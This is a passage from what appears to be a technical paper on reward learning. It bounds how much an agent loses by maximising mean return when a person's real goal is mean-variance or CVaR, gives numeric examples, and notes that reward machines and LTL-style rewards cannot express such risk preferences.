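Neither Subramani and colleagues nor Skalse and Abate bound the loss from such errors. Simple bounds follow from the definitions if the learner recovers the person's return correctly, the agent maximises its mean, and all returns lie in a range of width D. If the person's real goal is mean-variance with weight λ, the agent loses at most λD²/4, because the variance can't exceed D²/4 and no policy's mean-variance score exceeds its mean return. If the goal is CVaR at level α, the agent loses at most (1 − α)D, because a policy's mean return can't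 exceed its CVaR by more than that.

The agent's loss can come arbitrarily close to these bounds. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.04, the agent prefers an even chance of 0 or 10 to a sure return just below 5, and so loses almost 1, the most the bound allows. With CVaR at α = 0.05, it prefers a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise to a sure return just below 9.5. The gamble's CVaR is 0, so the agent loses almost 9.5, nearly the whole range. It may therefore be safe to ignore mild variance aversion, but not concern about rare bad outcomes. These bounds apply to an agent that maximises the mean of the person's return, and another Markov reward might come closer to the person's goal.

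Subramani and colleagues cite early work on learning reward machines, LTL formulas and limit-average rewards, which could capture preferences about the order of events or long-run behaviour. But each still averages a value over trajectories, so none can represent variance or CVaR in general. They also can't capture whether the agent could have gone back, because a trajectory alone doesn't show this.
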